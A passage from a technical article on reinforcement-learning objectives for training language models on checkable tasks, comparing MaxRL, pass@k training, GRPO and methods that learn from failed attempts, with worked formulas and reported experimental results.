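and (1−p)^k is 1 − pass@k, so taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½·∇pass@2 + ⅓·∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary training keeps only the first term. The k-th term equals (1−p)^(k−1)·∇p, from the multiplier for pass@k, and summing over all k gives ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

MaxRL estimates these terms together. The policy gradient is the sum of π(y)·∇log π(y) over correct attempts, and dividing it by p gives the average of ∇log π(y) over those attempts. So MaxRL samples a group of attempts, adds up ∇log π(y) for the successes and divides by the number of successes, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number of attempts. If a group has no successes, MaxRL makes no update from it.

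Those empty groups are the reason the method falls short of log p. A group of G attempts contains a success with probability 1−(1−p)^G, and when it does, the average over its successes has an expected value of ∇log p. The expected update is therefore

[1−(1−p)^G]/p · ∇p,

which is exactly the first G terms of the series. Sampling more attempts brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise.

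To reduce noise, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the average gradient of all the attempts, which is zero in expectation. They skip this step in groups where every attempt failed, which removes one term of the series and leaves G−1. A correct attempt then gets an advantage of (1−q)/q, and a wrong one gets −1. MaxRL therefore divides by the group's mean reward, while GRPO divides by its standard deviation.

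With one success in eight attempts, MaxRL gives the success a weight of 7 and each failure −1, while GRPO gives 2.65 and −0.38. With four successes, both methods give +1 and −1. With six, MaxRL gives 0.33 and −1, while GRPO gives 0.58 and −1.73.

### How much of the weight reaches a hard problem

The weight on ∇p exaggerates how much a hard problem counts, because ∇p itself contains a factor of p(1−p), which shrinks as p falls. The last two columns of the table therefore show each weight multiplied by that factor.

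| Objective | Weight on ∇p | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Times p(1−p), at 0.01 | Times p(1−p), at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Pass@8 | 8(1−p)^7 | 7.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| GRPO times failure rate | √((1−p)/p) | 9.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| log p, first 16 terms | [1−(1−p)^16]/p | 14.9 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
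| log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Of these weights, only 1/p fully offsets the shrinking gradient. It leaves a factor of 1−p, which approaches 1 for the hardest problems, while the values in every other row go to zero as p does. Pass@8 gives a larger value for the hard problem than for the problem with p = 0.5 (0.07 against 0.02), but only because its value for the latter is so small.

The row for 16 terms shows how far MaxRL in practice is from the full logarithm. At p = 0.01, few groups of 16 contain a success. Those groups produce a nearly full-sized update, and the rest produce none.

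The factor in GRPO's row is for unlimited attempts, and small groups lower it further. With 16 attempts, it averages about 0.04 at p = 0.01, so MaxRL's typical update on such a problem is nearly four times as large as GRPO's.

### MaxRL in experiments

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where log p can be computed directly. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely matched training on the exact log p, while REINFORCE made almost no progress when its starting success rate was low.

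They then trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve mazes, using a million different mazes to avoid repetition. The comparison included RLOO, which is pass@1 training with the other attempts' average reward as the baseline. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, on pass@k at every k they measured.

In a third experiment, the 360M-parameter model SmolLM2 was trained for up to 50 epochs on a fixed set of school word problems from GSM8K. With GRPO or RLOO, its pass@1 peaked after about 10 epochs. With MaxRL, pass@1 rose more slowly at first but overtook both at around 30 epochs and was still improving at the end. Pass@k fell heavily with GRPO and RLOO, and much less with MaxRL.

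The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 256 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL had similar or better pass@1 than GRPO and higher pass@k. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k, assuming a perfect checker picks out a correct one. MaxRL's pass@k was higher than the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

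A different group, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), got a less favourable result for MaxRL in *Beyond the Mean*. They trained the same two base models on 7,500 MATH problems and measured single-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks. MaxRL averaged 33.8% against GRPO's 33.9% on the smaller model, and 43.5% against 45.0% on the larger one. Giving MaxRL 16 attempts per problem instead of 8 did not close the gap.

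The two results differ on pass@1 for the 4B model, but they do not directly contradict each other, since MaxRL's main advantage is in pass@k. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues used only 16 problems per step, so a single rare success could dominate an update far more easily than in a batch of 256.

### Heavier weights and noisier updates

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) generalises the logarithm by weighting a problem with success rate p by p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives pass@1 training, γ = 1 gives log p, and larger values give hard problems even more weight. As in MaxRL, each value of γ has an unbiased estimator for a version of the objective truncated at the group size. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the update before any baseline is that attempt's gradient times 1/8 for γ = 0, 1 for γ = 1 and 4.5 for γ = 2.

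The drawback is noise, because the variance of an update grows with the square of this factor. Zheng also notes that a heavier weight usually makes the whole update larger, so a fair comparison has to hold the step length fixed. Ignoring noise, plain pass@1 training gives the largest gain in pass@1 for one small step of fixed length, because a quantity increases fastest along its own gradient. The argument for log p therefore has to depend on its effects over many steps. Zheng concludes from a theoretical argument that the best γ depends on the metric, the problems and the noise, so γ = 1 is a reference point and not the best choice in general.

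Zhang and colleagues offer a more intuitive objective, Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO), which minimises the expected number of attempts until the first success, with the count capped at T+1. This is the same as minimising the sum, for k from 1 to T, of the probability that k attempts all fail. MaxRL minimises a similar sum but divides the k-th term by k. Without the cap, the expected number of attempts is 1/p and the weight is 1/p², which is Zheng's γ = 2, so a problem with p = 0.01 would get a weight of 10,000.

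The tested version is much milder because it uses T = 4. With one success in eight attempts, it gives the success a weight of 6.8 and each failure −0.97, almost the same as MaxRL. With four successes in eight, it gives each success +1.6 and each failure −1.6, while MaxRL gives +1 and −1. It therefore favours hard problems less than MaxRL does.

This version had the best average accuracy in their comparison, at 34.7% on the smaller model, only 0.8 points above GRPO, and 47.6% on the larger. Its pass@16 on the larger model was 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for GRPO. Values of T above 4 made results substantially worse, which they attribute to noise in estimating the extra terms. For each method they report the checkpoint with the best average score, which inflates all the figures.

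The variance of the gradient estimate also matters when the objective stays the same. Takashiro and colleagues compared their leave-two-out baseline with PKPO, which has the same expected gradient but higher variance. Over five mathematics benchmarks, their version improved average pass@256 by 2.4% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With their baseline, an attempt's advantage is the average best reward in sets of k attempts that include it, minus the average best reward in sets that leave it out.

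### Extending the logarithm to graded rewards

MaxRL needs a right-or-wrong reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every possible threshold as a pass mark. The method, TailRL, takes the log-probability that an attempt scores above each threshold and maximises the average over all thresholds. With a right-or-wrong reward, every threshold marks the same attempts as successes, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

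To estimate the gradient, TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the attempts that clear it. Suppose three attempts score 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. All three clear the thresholds up to 0.2, so they split that credit and get 0.067 each. Only the third clears the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9, so it gets another 0.7.

The clearest test of learning from rare successes used mazes in which only a shortest path earned full reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied the amount of supervised training before reinforcement learning, so the starting models found a shortest path between about 0.01% and 1% of the time. At the lowest starting rates, TailRL improved reliably, but GRPO and RLOO did not. The gap between the methods narrowed as the starting rate rose, which is expected if the extra weight matters mainly for rare successes. PKPO improved pass@1 from every starting point but remained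 behind TailRL.

In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B rewrote slow C++ programs and earned a reward equal to the speed-up, or zero if the new program was wrong. GRPO and RLOO taught it to copy the input, which is safe and earns a reward of 1. Under TailRL it made more mistakes but averaged a reward of 2.92. The best of its 1,024 attempts at each test program ran 7.7 times as fast as the input on average, while the best attempts under GRPO and RLOO were no faster than the input. Tajwar co-wrote both the TailRL and MaxRL papers, so these results are not independent support for MaxRL.

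### Lucky guesses and checker mistakes

An objective that magnifies rare successes also magnifies rare false ones. These include lucky guesses, which earn the same reward as sound solutions. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the success probability as

p = s + (1−s)·g,

where s is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and g is the chance of hitting it some other way. They call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing *spurious*.

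If a problem's answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, a random guess is right one time in 21, so g is about 4.8%. If the model reasons its way to the answer 1% of the time and guesses otherwise, p is about 5.7%, and roughly five in six of its successes are guesses. With these odds, 38% of groups of 16 attempts contain exactly one success. GRPO gives that success an advantage of 3.87 and MaxRL gives it 15, while both give a success in an evenly split group an advantage of 1.

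Multiple-choice questions produce more false successes, but each one gets less weight. With four options and the same 1% chance of reasoning to the answer, about 96% of successes are guesses. But the success rate p is about 26%, so the weight 1/p is only about 4. The magnification is strongest when guessing rarely works and reasoning works even more rarely.

Guessable answers also occur in datasets that look open-ended. Wang and colleagues classified 56% of the answers in MATH's training set, by their form, as coming from a limited range. For more than half of those problems, a random guess would be right at most 1% of the time, so the 56% figure overstates the danger. The larger concern is the 24% of the dataset whose answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10. A model probably guesses better than random, because answers like 0, 1 and 2 are so common.

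Weighting by 1/p also magnifies checker mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts and the model truly solves a problem one time in 1,000. Then p is about 1.1%, and about ten out of eleven successes are false. The weight is as large as for any other problem with the same p, and each update makes the accepted mistake more likely. The weight shrinks as the mistake becomes common, so it matters most at the start, when it helps determine whether the model learns the mistake.

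Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct attempt the same advantage, however rare it is. Wrong attempts share a total penalty equal to the correct attempts' total advantage, so the advantages still sum to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with 16 attempts per problem and tested it on eight benchmarks. On the four whose answers come from a small set, average accuracy rose from 38.5% with GRPO to 43.1% with SignBalance. On the four with open answers, the average barely changed, from 30.0% to 30.1%.

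We would expect this pattern if GRPO had been rewarding guesses, but it is not strong evidence that the advantages were the cause, because DAPO reached 42.8% on the same four small-answer benchmarks by keeping GRPO's advantage formula and changing other parts of training.

SignBalance also removes the extra weight on hard problems. By the method of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, its advantages correspond to a weight of 1/(1−p), which is about 1 at p = 0.01, 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9, so problems the model has nearly solved get the most weight. To keep the extra weight on rare successes, a developer would have to prevent false successes, for example by rewriting multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones and checking the answers more strictly.

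## What can a model learn from its failed attempts?

Giving rare successes more weight still makes little use of the failures, which are most of the data on a hard problem. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from failures alone. They split the training signal into *positive sample reinforcement*, which trains only on correct attempts and raises their probability, and *negative sample reinforcement*, which trains only on wrong attempts and lowers their probability.

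### Training on successes or failures alone

Each correct attempt earned +1 and each wrong one −1. One copy of the model trained only on the correct attempts and another only on the wrong ones. Neither training run subtracted an average reward, which would have cancelled the whole signal, so the −1 penalty applied even in groups where every attempt failed.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the 7,500 problems of MATH with 8 attempts per problem. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also trained it with GRPO and with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to supply the baseline. They then drew 256 attempts at each test problem. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@256, in percent.

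| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100 |
| GRPO | 76.3, 95.5 | 10.3, 50.0 | 61.7, 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6, 96.3 | 8.5, 43.3 | 62.0, 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6, 96.7 | 10.6, 56.7 | 62.0, 97.5 |

The model trained only on failures came within a percentage point of GRPO on pass@1 in all three tests, although no update directly raised the probability of a correct attempt. It also kept the base model's pass@256, while the model trained only on successes fell below it. The success-only model had the best pass@1 on AIME and AMC, but on AIME it was already behind GRPO at k = 2 (14.1% against 14.7%).

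On the two small benchmarks, the differences from GRPO at k = 256 are weak evidence because each amounts to one problem. The GRPO runs also penalized drift from the starting model, while the two split runs did not. The 5.7-point gap between the split runs on MATH is more convincing. It fits Zhu and colleagues' measurements of *entropy*, which is how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly when they trained on successes and stayed close to the base model's when they trained on failures.

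The comparison was repeated with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage and was trained with thinking switched off. Training on failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, both close to the 94.5% that the model already reached with thinking switched on. Training on successes did not improve pass@1. The model clearly had the ability before training, so these gains came from bringing out an existing skill.

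*Weighted REINFORCE* keeps both signals but multiplies the positive one by 0.1, so a correct attempt gets +0.1 and a wrong one −1. On MATH it tied for the best pass@1 and had the best or equal-best score at every k up to 64. On AIME 2025 it was best or equal-best at every k above 1. The small positive signal also seems to help keep training stable. Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of updates on failures alone, but not with the weighted version.

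### One update over four tokens

A language model gives each possible next token v a raw score z_v, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

When the model samples token y, the gradient of log π_y with respect to the logits is 1 − π_y for y and −π_v for every other token v. A reward moves the logits in this direction, and a penalty moves them in the opposite direction. Zhu and colleagues write the gradient with an extra factor of π_y, which changes the size of the whole update but not its proportions across tokens.

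Suppose the next token can be A, B, C or D. A and D lead to wrong answers, and B and C lead to right ones by different routes. The table shows the probabilities after one update with a step size of 1 and an advantage of +1 or −1.

| Token | Before | Penalise A | Reward B | Penalise D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 50% | 32% | 28% | 58% |
| B (right) | 30% | 43% | 56% | 28% |
| C (right) | 15% | 19% | 12% | 12% |
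| D (wrong) | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising A lowers its logit by 0.5 and raises the logits of B, C and D by their current probabilities of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Tokens that were already more likely therefore gain more. The probabilities shift even more unevenly than the logits. B held 60% of the probability outside A, but it receives about three quarters of what A loses.

Rewarding B raises its logit by 0.7 and lowers each other route's logit by that route's current probability. The chance of taking a right route rises from 45% to 68%, slightly more than the 62% from penalising A. But C falls from 15% to 12%, even though it also leads to a right answer. If B keeps being sampled and rewarded, the model gradually stops taking C.

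Zhu and colleagues point out two other useful properties of penalties. A penalty lowers the logit of a token with 99% probability by only 0.01, so it does little damage to the ordinary grammar in a wrong answer. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem. An entropy bonus, a common way to keep a model's answers varied, has neither property. It makes likely tokens less likely and unlikely ones more likely, whether or not they are sensible.

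### Why the two signals differ at all

The probabilities of all possible attempts sum to 1, so lowering the total probability of wrong attempts is the same as raising p, the probability of a correct one. Training only on successes and training only on failures therefore have the same expected gradient, ∇p. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, training on successes is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and training on failures is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. Multiplying the positive signal by 0.1 also leaves the expected direction unchanged.

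The difference in results must therefore come from training on limited samples, and from practical details such as making several updates with each batch. In the four-token example, when training rewards successes, C's probability rises on average because the model sometimes samples C. But it falls every time the model samples B instead. A rare route can go many updates without being sampled, and the further its probability falls, the less likely the model is to sample it again. When training penalises A, the probabilities of B and C both rise even if the model samples neither.

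### A penalty does not identify the right answer

A penalty lowers the probability of one answer, and the model's existing probabilities determine where the lost probability goes. This works well when the next most likely answer is a good one. But a model might give probabilities of 50%, 30% and 19.9% to three wrong answers, A, B and C, and 0.1% to the only right answer, D. Penalising A then raises B from 30% to 43%, but D only from 0.1% to 0.105%. If the model instead samples D and training rewards it, a single update raises D to 0.39%.

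When the right step is very unlikely, a penalty mostly replaces one mistake with another. Each penalty changes D very little, but penalties are far more frequent than rewards, so the two signals are equal on average. Zhu and colleagues also describe learning from failures as refining the model's existing knowledge, but they caution that they tested mainly Qwen models, which reason well before this training starts.

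Ordinary training with both signals also keeps the model close to its original predictions. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) compared base and trained models on the same text, at the 10% of positions where their predictions differed most. Even at those positions, 89% to 99% of the trained model's top choices were already among the base model's top three. However, at the very start of an answer, training could make a previously unlikely first token dominant.

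### Does the split hold on other models?

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained the models on the DAPO mathematics problems for 300 steps and compared the results with the DAPO algorithm, which learns from both successful and failed attempts. This is a different group from Tang, Zheng and colleagues, who devised the lone-success rule.

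They confirmed part of the pattern. Training on successes lowered entropy and shortened answers, while training on failures kept entropy higher and made answers longer. The effect on accuracy depended on the model:

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either signal alone improved the model, but less than both together. Training on failures matched DAPO's pass@32 without exceeding it.
- On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, either signal alone made the model worse.
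- On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on successes taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Training on failures made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

Given the softmax example, we would expect penalties without any reward to produce garbled text like this. Each penalty moves probability away from likely tokens, and after enough penalties some of that probability reaches tokens that make no sense. Training length may also explain part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who themselves saw a decline in long runs. Tang and colleagues' reported batch sizes imply 16 updates per step, or 4,800 in total.

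They also counted short word sequences in the models' answers. Training on failures produced the largest share of sequences that had never appeared before, while training on successes produced the largest share that had appeared in earlier correct answers. They call the share of new sequences "discovery", but garbled text would also score highly on it, so novelty alone does not show that the model is finding useful new reasoning.

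The weighted version did better. Tang and colleagues tested it on all three models, and its average single-attempt accuracy across five benchmarks was higher than DAPO's by 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.2 on Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.8 on the distilled model. These are best-checkpoint scores, so they are somewhat inflated, but they suggest that stronger penalties can help models that penalties alone would damage.

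Another test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B multiplied either the positive or the negative advantages by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Doubling the positive advantages had much the same effect as halving the negative ones, so the ratio between them mattered more than their absolute sizes. The best result came from giving positive advantages half their usual weight relative to negative ones.

With GRPO's advantages, strengthening the penalties for wrong attempts in this way shifts weight from hard problems towards those the model has nearly solved. If the model solves a problem with probability p and groups are large, correct attempts contribute √((1−p)/p)·∇p to the average update and wrong ones contribute √(p/(1−p))·∇p. At p = 0.1 these factors are 3 and 0.33, and at p = 0.9 they are reversed. Stronger penalties don't cause this shift with Zhu and colleagues' fixed rewards of +1 and −1.

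### Changing the update token by token

The last column of the four-token table shows a problem with simply making penalties stronger. D is wrong, but penalising it raises A, the most likely token, from 50% to 58%. A is also wrong, so the chance of taking a right route falls from 45% to 41%. Following earlier work, *SimKO* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Penalising an unlikely token concentrates probability on the most likely one, whereas probability spreads out if the most likely token is the one penalised.

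Researchers tracked the probabilities of the model's top three candidates for each token during training. Under GRPO, the first candidate's probability approached 1, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B the second and third fell to between one in a hundred million and one in ten billion. Training on successes made this concentration worse, while training on failures partly relieved it. Models with more concentrated probabilities also had lower pass@k, but a correlation across a few training methods cannot establish that concentration lowers pass@k.

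SimKO changes the update only at tokens where entropy is high, since these are the points where an answer could plausibly go in different directions. It treats correct and wrong attempts differently:

- In a correct attempt, it shares part of the reward among the K most likely candidates. The sampled token gets a share of 1 − α, and the remaining α is split equally among those K candidates.
- In a wrong attempt, it multiplies the penalty by a factor above 1 if the sampled token was the model's first choice, and otherwise leaves the penalty unchanged.

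With K = 3 and α = 0.3 as illustrative values, the update that rewards B lowers C's logit by 0.05, compared with 0.15 under the ordinary update, so C ends at 14% instead of 12%. But A also gets a share of the reward and ends at 33% instead of 28%. The method cannot distinguish right from wrong among the likely alternatives, so it relies on the model's existing ranking, just as a penalty does.

Peng and colleagues report higher pass@k than GRPO for k up to 256 on mathematics and logic benchmarks, with no loss in pass@1.

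Tang and colleagues' related method, A3PO, doubles the advantage of the least likely fifth of tokens in correct attempts and the most likely fifth in wrong ones. The extra weight shrinks steadily and disappears after 200 steps, because keeping it longer made training unstable. On the same five benchmarks, A3PO beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the model. Adding the extra weight only in correct attempts or only in wrong ones raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on the three mathematics benchmarks from 48.3% to 50.8%, and adding it in both raised the average to 53.2%.

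### When a wrong attempt contains right steps

GRPO gives every token in a wrong attempt the same penalty, even if most of the reasoning is sound. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model counting the odd primes below 30. The correct attempt lists nine. A wrong attempt uses nearly the same method, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and answers eight. Penalising the whole attempt also penalises the steps that the correct attempt needs.

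To measure the damage, they took groups of 8 attempts that included both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they started from the same model, made one GRPO update and checked how the log-probability of the correct attempts had changed. It barely rose for many problems and fell for some. When they repeated the update without penalizing the wrong attempts, the gains were often several times larger. The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong attempts that were nearly correct or had the right answer in the wrong format.

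Their analysis traces the effect to two similarities between a token in a wrong attempt and a token in a correct one. The first is between the model's internal states just before each token. The second is between its prediction errors, which are the differences between the token sampled and the probabilities the model gave. If both similarities are high, as when the same word appears at the same stage of the same argument, lowering one token's probability also lowers the other's.

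A correct attempt can become less likely without the model getting worse. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and one correct attempt shares its opening with three wrong ones. GRPO gives that opening a net weight of 1 − 3 = −2, so it becomes less likely. This is reasonable because the opening led to a right answer only a quarter of the time, while the whole group succeeded half the time. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, penalties for wrong attempts helped overall, even though they held back some correct attempts. Removing the penalties entirely reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%.

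Their remedy, NTHR, scores each token in a wrong attempt by how much penalising it would lower the probability of the group's correct attempts, then reduces or removes the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In the one-update test, NTHR raised the correct attempts' log-probability more than GRPO did on every problem. Removing penalties from randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. NTHR beat GRPO by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and by 1.8 points when that model was trained on a harder dataset. The largest gain was 2.4 points, on Qwen2.5-3B, but it came entirely from AMC, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, a difference of five problems out of 40 with one answer per problem. The same model's scores fell on two larger benchmarks, MATH500 and Olympiad.

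In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng and colleagues later scored the tokens of correct attempts as well as wrong ones. In both kinds of attempt, training on some tokens made the correct attempts more likely, and training on others made them less likely. Most tokens had little effect, and training on only the influential ones performed about as well as ordinary GRPO. Giving more weight to the helpful tokens improved accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token, while giving more weight to the tokens that made correct attempts less likely improved pass@k, because it left more probability for answers the model had not yet sampled.

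### Penalties and collapse in search agents

Long tasks offer more opportunities to penalise good steps. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the reference answer, given only when the output had the required format. GRPO applied the resulting advantage to every search and to the final answer.

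They counted a search as probably correct if every document it returned had also turned up in a successful attempt at the same question. By this measure, 44% of the penalised searches by Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct. The measure is approximate but reasonable, since human judges found 89 of 100 sampled searches of this kind helpful. Early searches were the most likely to be penalised undeservedly, because a later mistake could still make the answer wrong.

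Training also collapsed. The models produced garbled text, then repeated the same tokens. With standard GRPO, this happened at step 58 of 205 on Qwen2.5-7B and at step 40 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the attempts in a group, but not necessarily over their tokens, because wrong attempts can be longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that training kept pushing the model away from well-formed but wrong answers, with too little positive signal to keep its output coherent.

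Their method, CalibAdv, makes three changes:

1. It reduces the penalty on a search according to the share of its documents that successful attempts also found. If two of three documents match, the penalty falls by two thirds.
2. At the final answer, it scales the positive advantages so that their total equals that of the negative ones.
3. It moves the marker that opens each reasoning passage into the prompt, so the marker no longer gets conflicting updates from right and wrong attempts.

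On seven question-answering benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 49.2 with standard GRPO to 56.7, and training did not collapse. The GRPO score comes from the last checkpoint saved before the GRPO run collapsed, so part of the gap is due to that run's much shorter period of useful training.

Moving the marker raised the average to 52.6, and then reducing the penalties on searches raised it to 56.3. Balancing the final answer added only 0.4 points more, but it eliminated the remaining nonsensical outputs, which had made up nearly 7% of the total. A cruder version that halved every penalty on searches reached 55.1. Much of the benefit therefore came from smaller penalties, whether or not they were well targeted.

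Wu and colleagues tested whether the imbalance itself causes collapse by varying the ratio on Qwen2.5-3B, without the other two changes. Equal totals gave the best score. Making the positive side weaker damaged the model's language and eventually caused collapse, while making it stronger kept training stable but lowered the highest reward the model reached. This is better evidence that the imbalance causes collapse than the correlation in the original runs, at least for search agents.

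They also tested an earlier remedy, which adds a term to discourage training updates that make correct attempts less likely. It prevented collapse on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, though average scores were about two points below CalibAdv's. Training Qwen2.5-3B with it produced no usable model.

Tang and colleagues found another way penalties can destabilise training. Developers often use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to compute the updates, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training on failures widened this gap, and increasing the weight of penalties widened it further. A3PO therefore removes its extra weight as training goes on.

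Zhu and colleagues recommend a ratio of positive to negative signal of 0.1, Tang and colleagues 0.5 and Wu and colleagues 1, but these ratios measure different things. Zhu and colleagues weight individual attempts, so the overall balance also depends on how many attempts are correct. If 70% of attempts succeed, a factor of 0.1 gives the successes a total weight of 0.07 for every 0.3 of penalty, a ratio of about 0.23. If only 1% succeed, the ratio is about 0.001, which is close to training on failures alone. A factor chosen for problems the model usually solves could therefore leave almost no positive signal on the hard ones.

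## What can be learned when every attempt fails?

Neither ordinary GRPO nor pass@k training penalizes an all-failed group. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that this makes pass@k a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt at a task far too hard for it. Other researchers have changed the advantages in all-failed groups so that the model can learn from them.

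### Yu's case against the pass@k objective

Yu starts from the multiplier on ∇p, k(1−p)^(k−1), which is largest when p is close to 0. But training has to estimate ∇p from sampled attempts, and if none succeeds, the estimate is 0 whatever the multiplier. At p = 0.001 and k = 8, the multiplier is 7.9, yet 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain only failures. Yu concludes that pass@k gives no signal where one is most needed.

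This is correct for all-failed groups, but it applies equally to pass@1, log p and any other objective that learns only from sampled successes, so it is no reason to prefer pass@1. It also describes the typical update, not the average one. PKPO's estimate is unbiased, so the updates from the 1.6% of groups with a success compensate for the missing signal in the rest.

The argument fails when successes are rare but still occur. At p = 0.05, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success, and pass@8 gives the problem far more weight relative to easier ones than pass@1 does. Walder and Karkhanis also report that pass@k training made progress on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, where pass@1 training stalled.

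Yu also considers a problem with two correct approaches, one that the model already uses and one that it rarely samples. As in the four-token example, training usually reinforces only the first, and pass@k and pass@1 converge as p approaches 1. Pass@1 training favors the first approach even more, however, because pass@k training shrinks the update once that approach succeeds often.

Yu reports no experiments, but Qu and colleagues tried pass@k training on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times out of 128. Raising k lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved within eight attempts. They used PKPO's transformed rewards without its baselines, and this version narrows the gap between the rewards for successes and failures. With one success in eight attempts and k = 4, the gap is 0.286 instead of 1. At k = 8, all eight attempts would get the same reward, so subtracting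 the group's mean would leave nothing to learn from. One of PKPO's baselines preserves the lone success's advantage in that case. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this version than against pass@k training in general, although no version can learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

### Adding a virtual success

The fixed penalty of −1 that Zhu and colleagues used applies even to groups in which every attempt failed, but it can destabilise training. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a run with these penalties in which the number of fully solved problems fell sharply. Their method, NGRPO, keeps GRPO's normalisation but computes each group's mean and standard deviation as if the group contained one extra, correct attempt. This virtual attempt has no text, so the model never trains on it.

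In an all-failed group of size G, the mean becomes 1/(G+1) and the standard deviation √G/(G+1), so every attempt gets an advantage of −1/√G, which is −0.35 with eight attempts and −0.25 with 16. Advantages also fall in mixed groups. With one success in eight attempts, the success's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.87, and each failure's falls from −0.38 to −0.53. Because the advantages now sum to less than zero, Nan and colleagues also set a tighter limit on how far one round of updates can lower a token's probability than on how far it can raise it.

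With Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH, the method raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 10.0% with GRPO to 10.9%. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 60.0%, a difference of two problems. On MATH, the gains were 0.6 points for pass@1 and 1.3 points for pass@256.

In an ablation by Nan and colleagues, all-failed groups accounted for about a quarter of NGRPO's gain over GRPO on AIME 2025 and about a third on AMC. The rest came from the changes to mixed groups and the limits on updates. They scored each method by the area under its pass@k curve for k from 1 to 256. On AIME 2025, GRPO scored 28.3, NGRPO without all-failed groups 30.5, and the full method 31.3. On AMC, the scores were 81.0, 84.4 and 86.1.

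### Penalising confident mistakes

NGRPO penalises every attempt in an all-failed group equally. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), which penalises a wrong answer more when the model is more confident in it. LENS treats the model's probabilities as predictions of which attempts are correct.

Suppose an ideal model would split its probability equally among all correct attempts, giving each a probability D. If a problem has exactly two correct attempts, D is 0.5. Feng and colleagues then interpret π(y)/D as the model's estimate of the chance that attempt y is correct. The log-likelihood of the checker's verdict is log(π/D) for a correct attempt and log(1 − π/D) for a wrong one. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, the gradients are

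- for a correct attempt, ∇log π;
- for a wrong attempt, −π/(D−π) · ∇log π.

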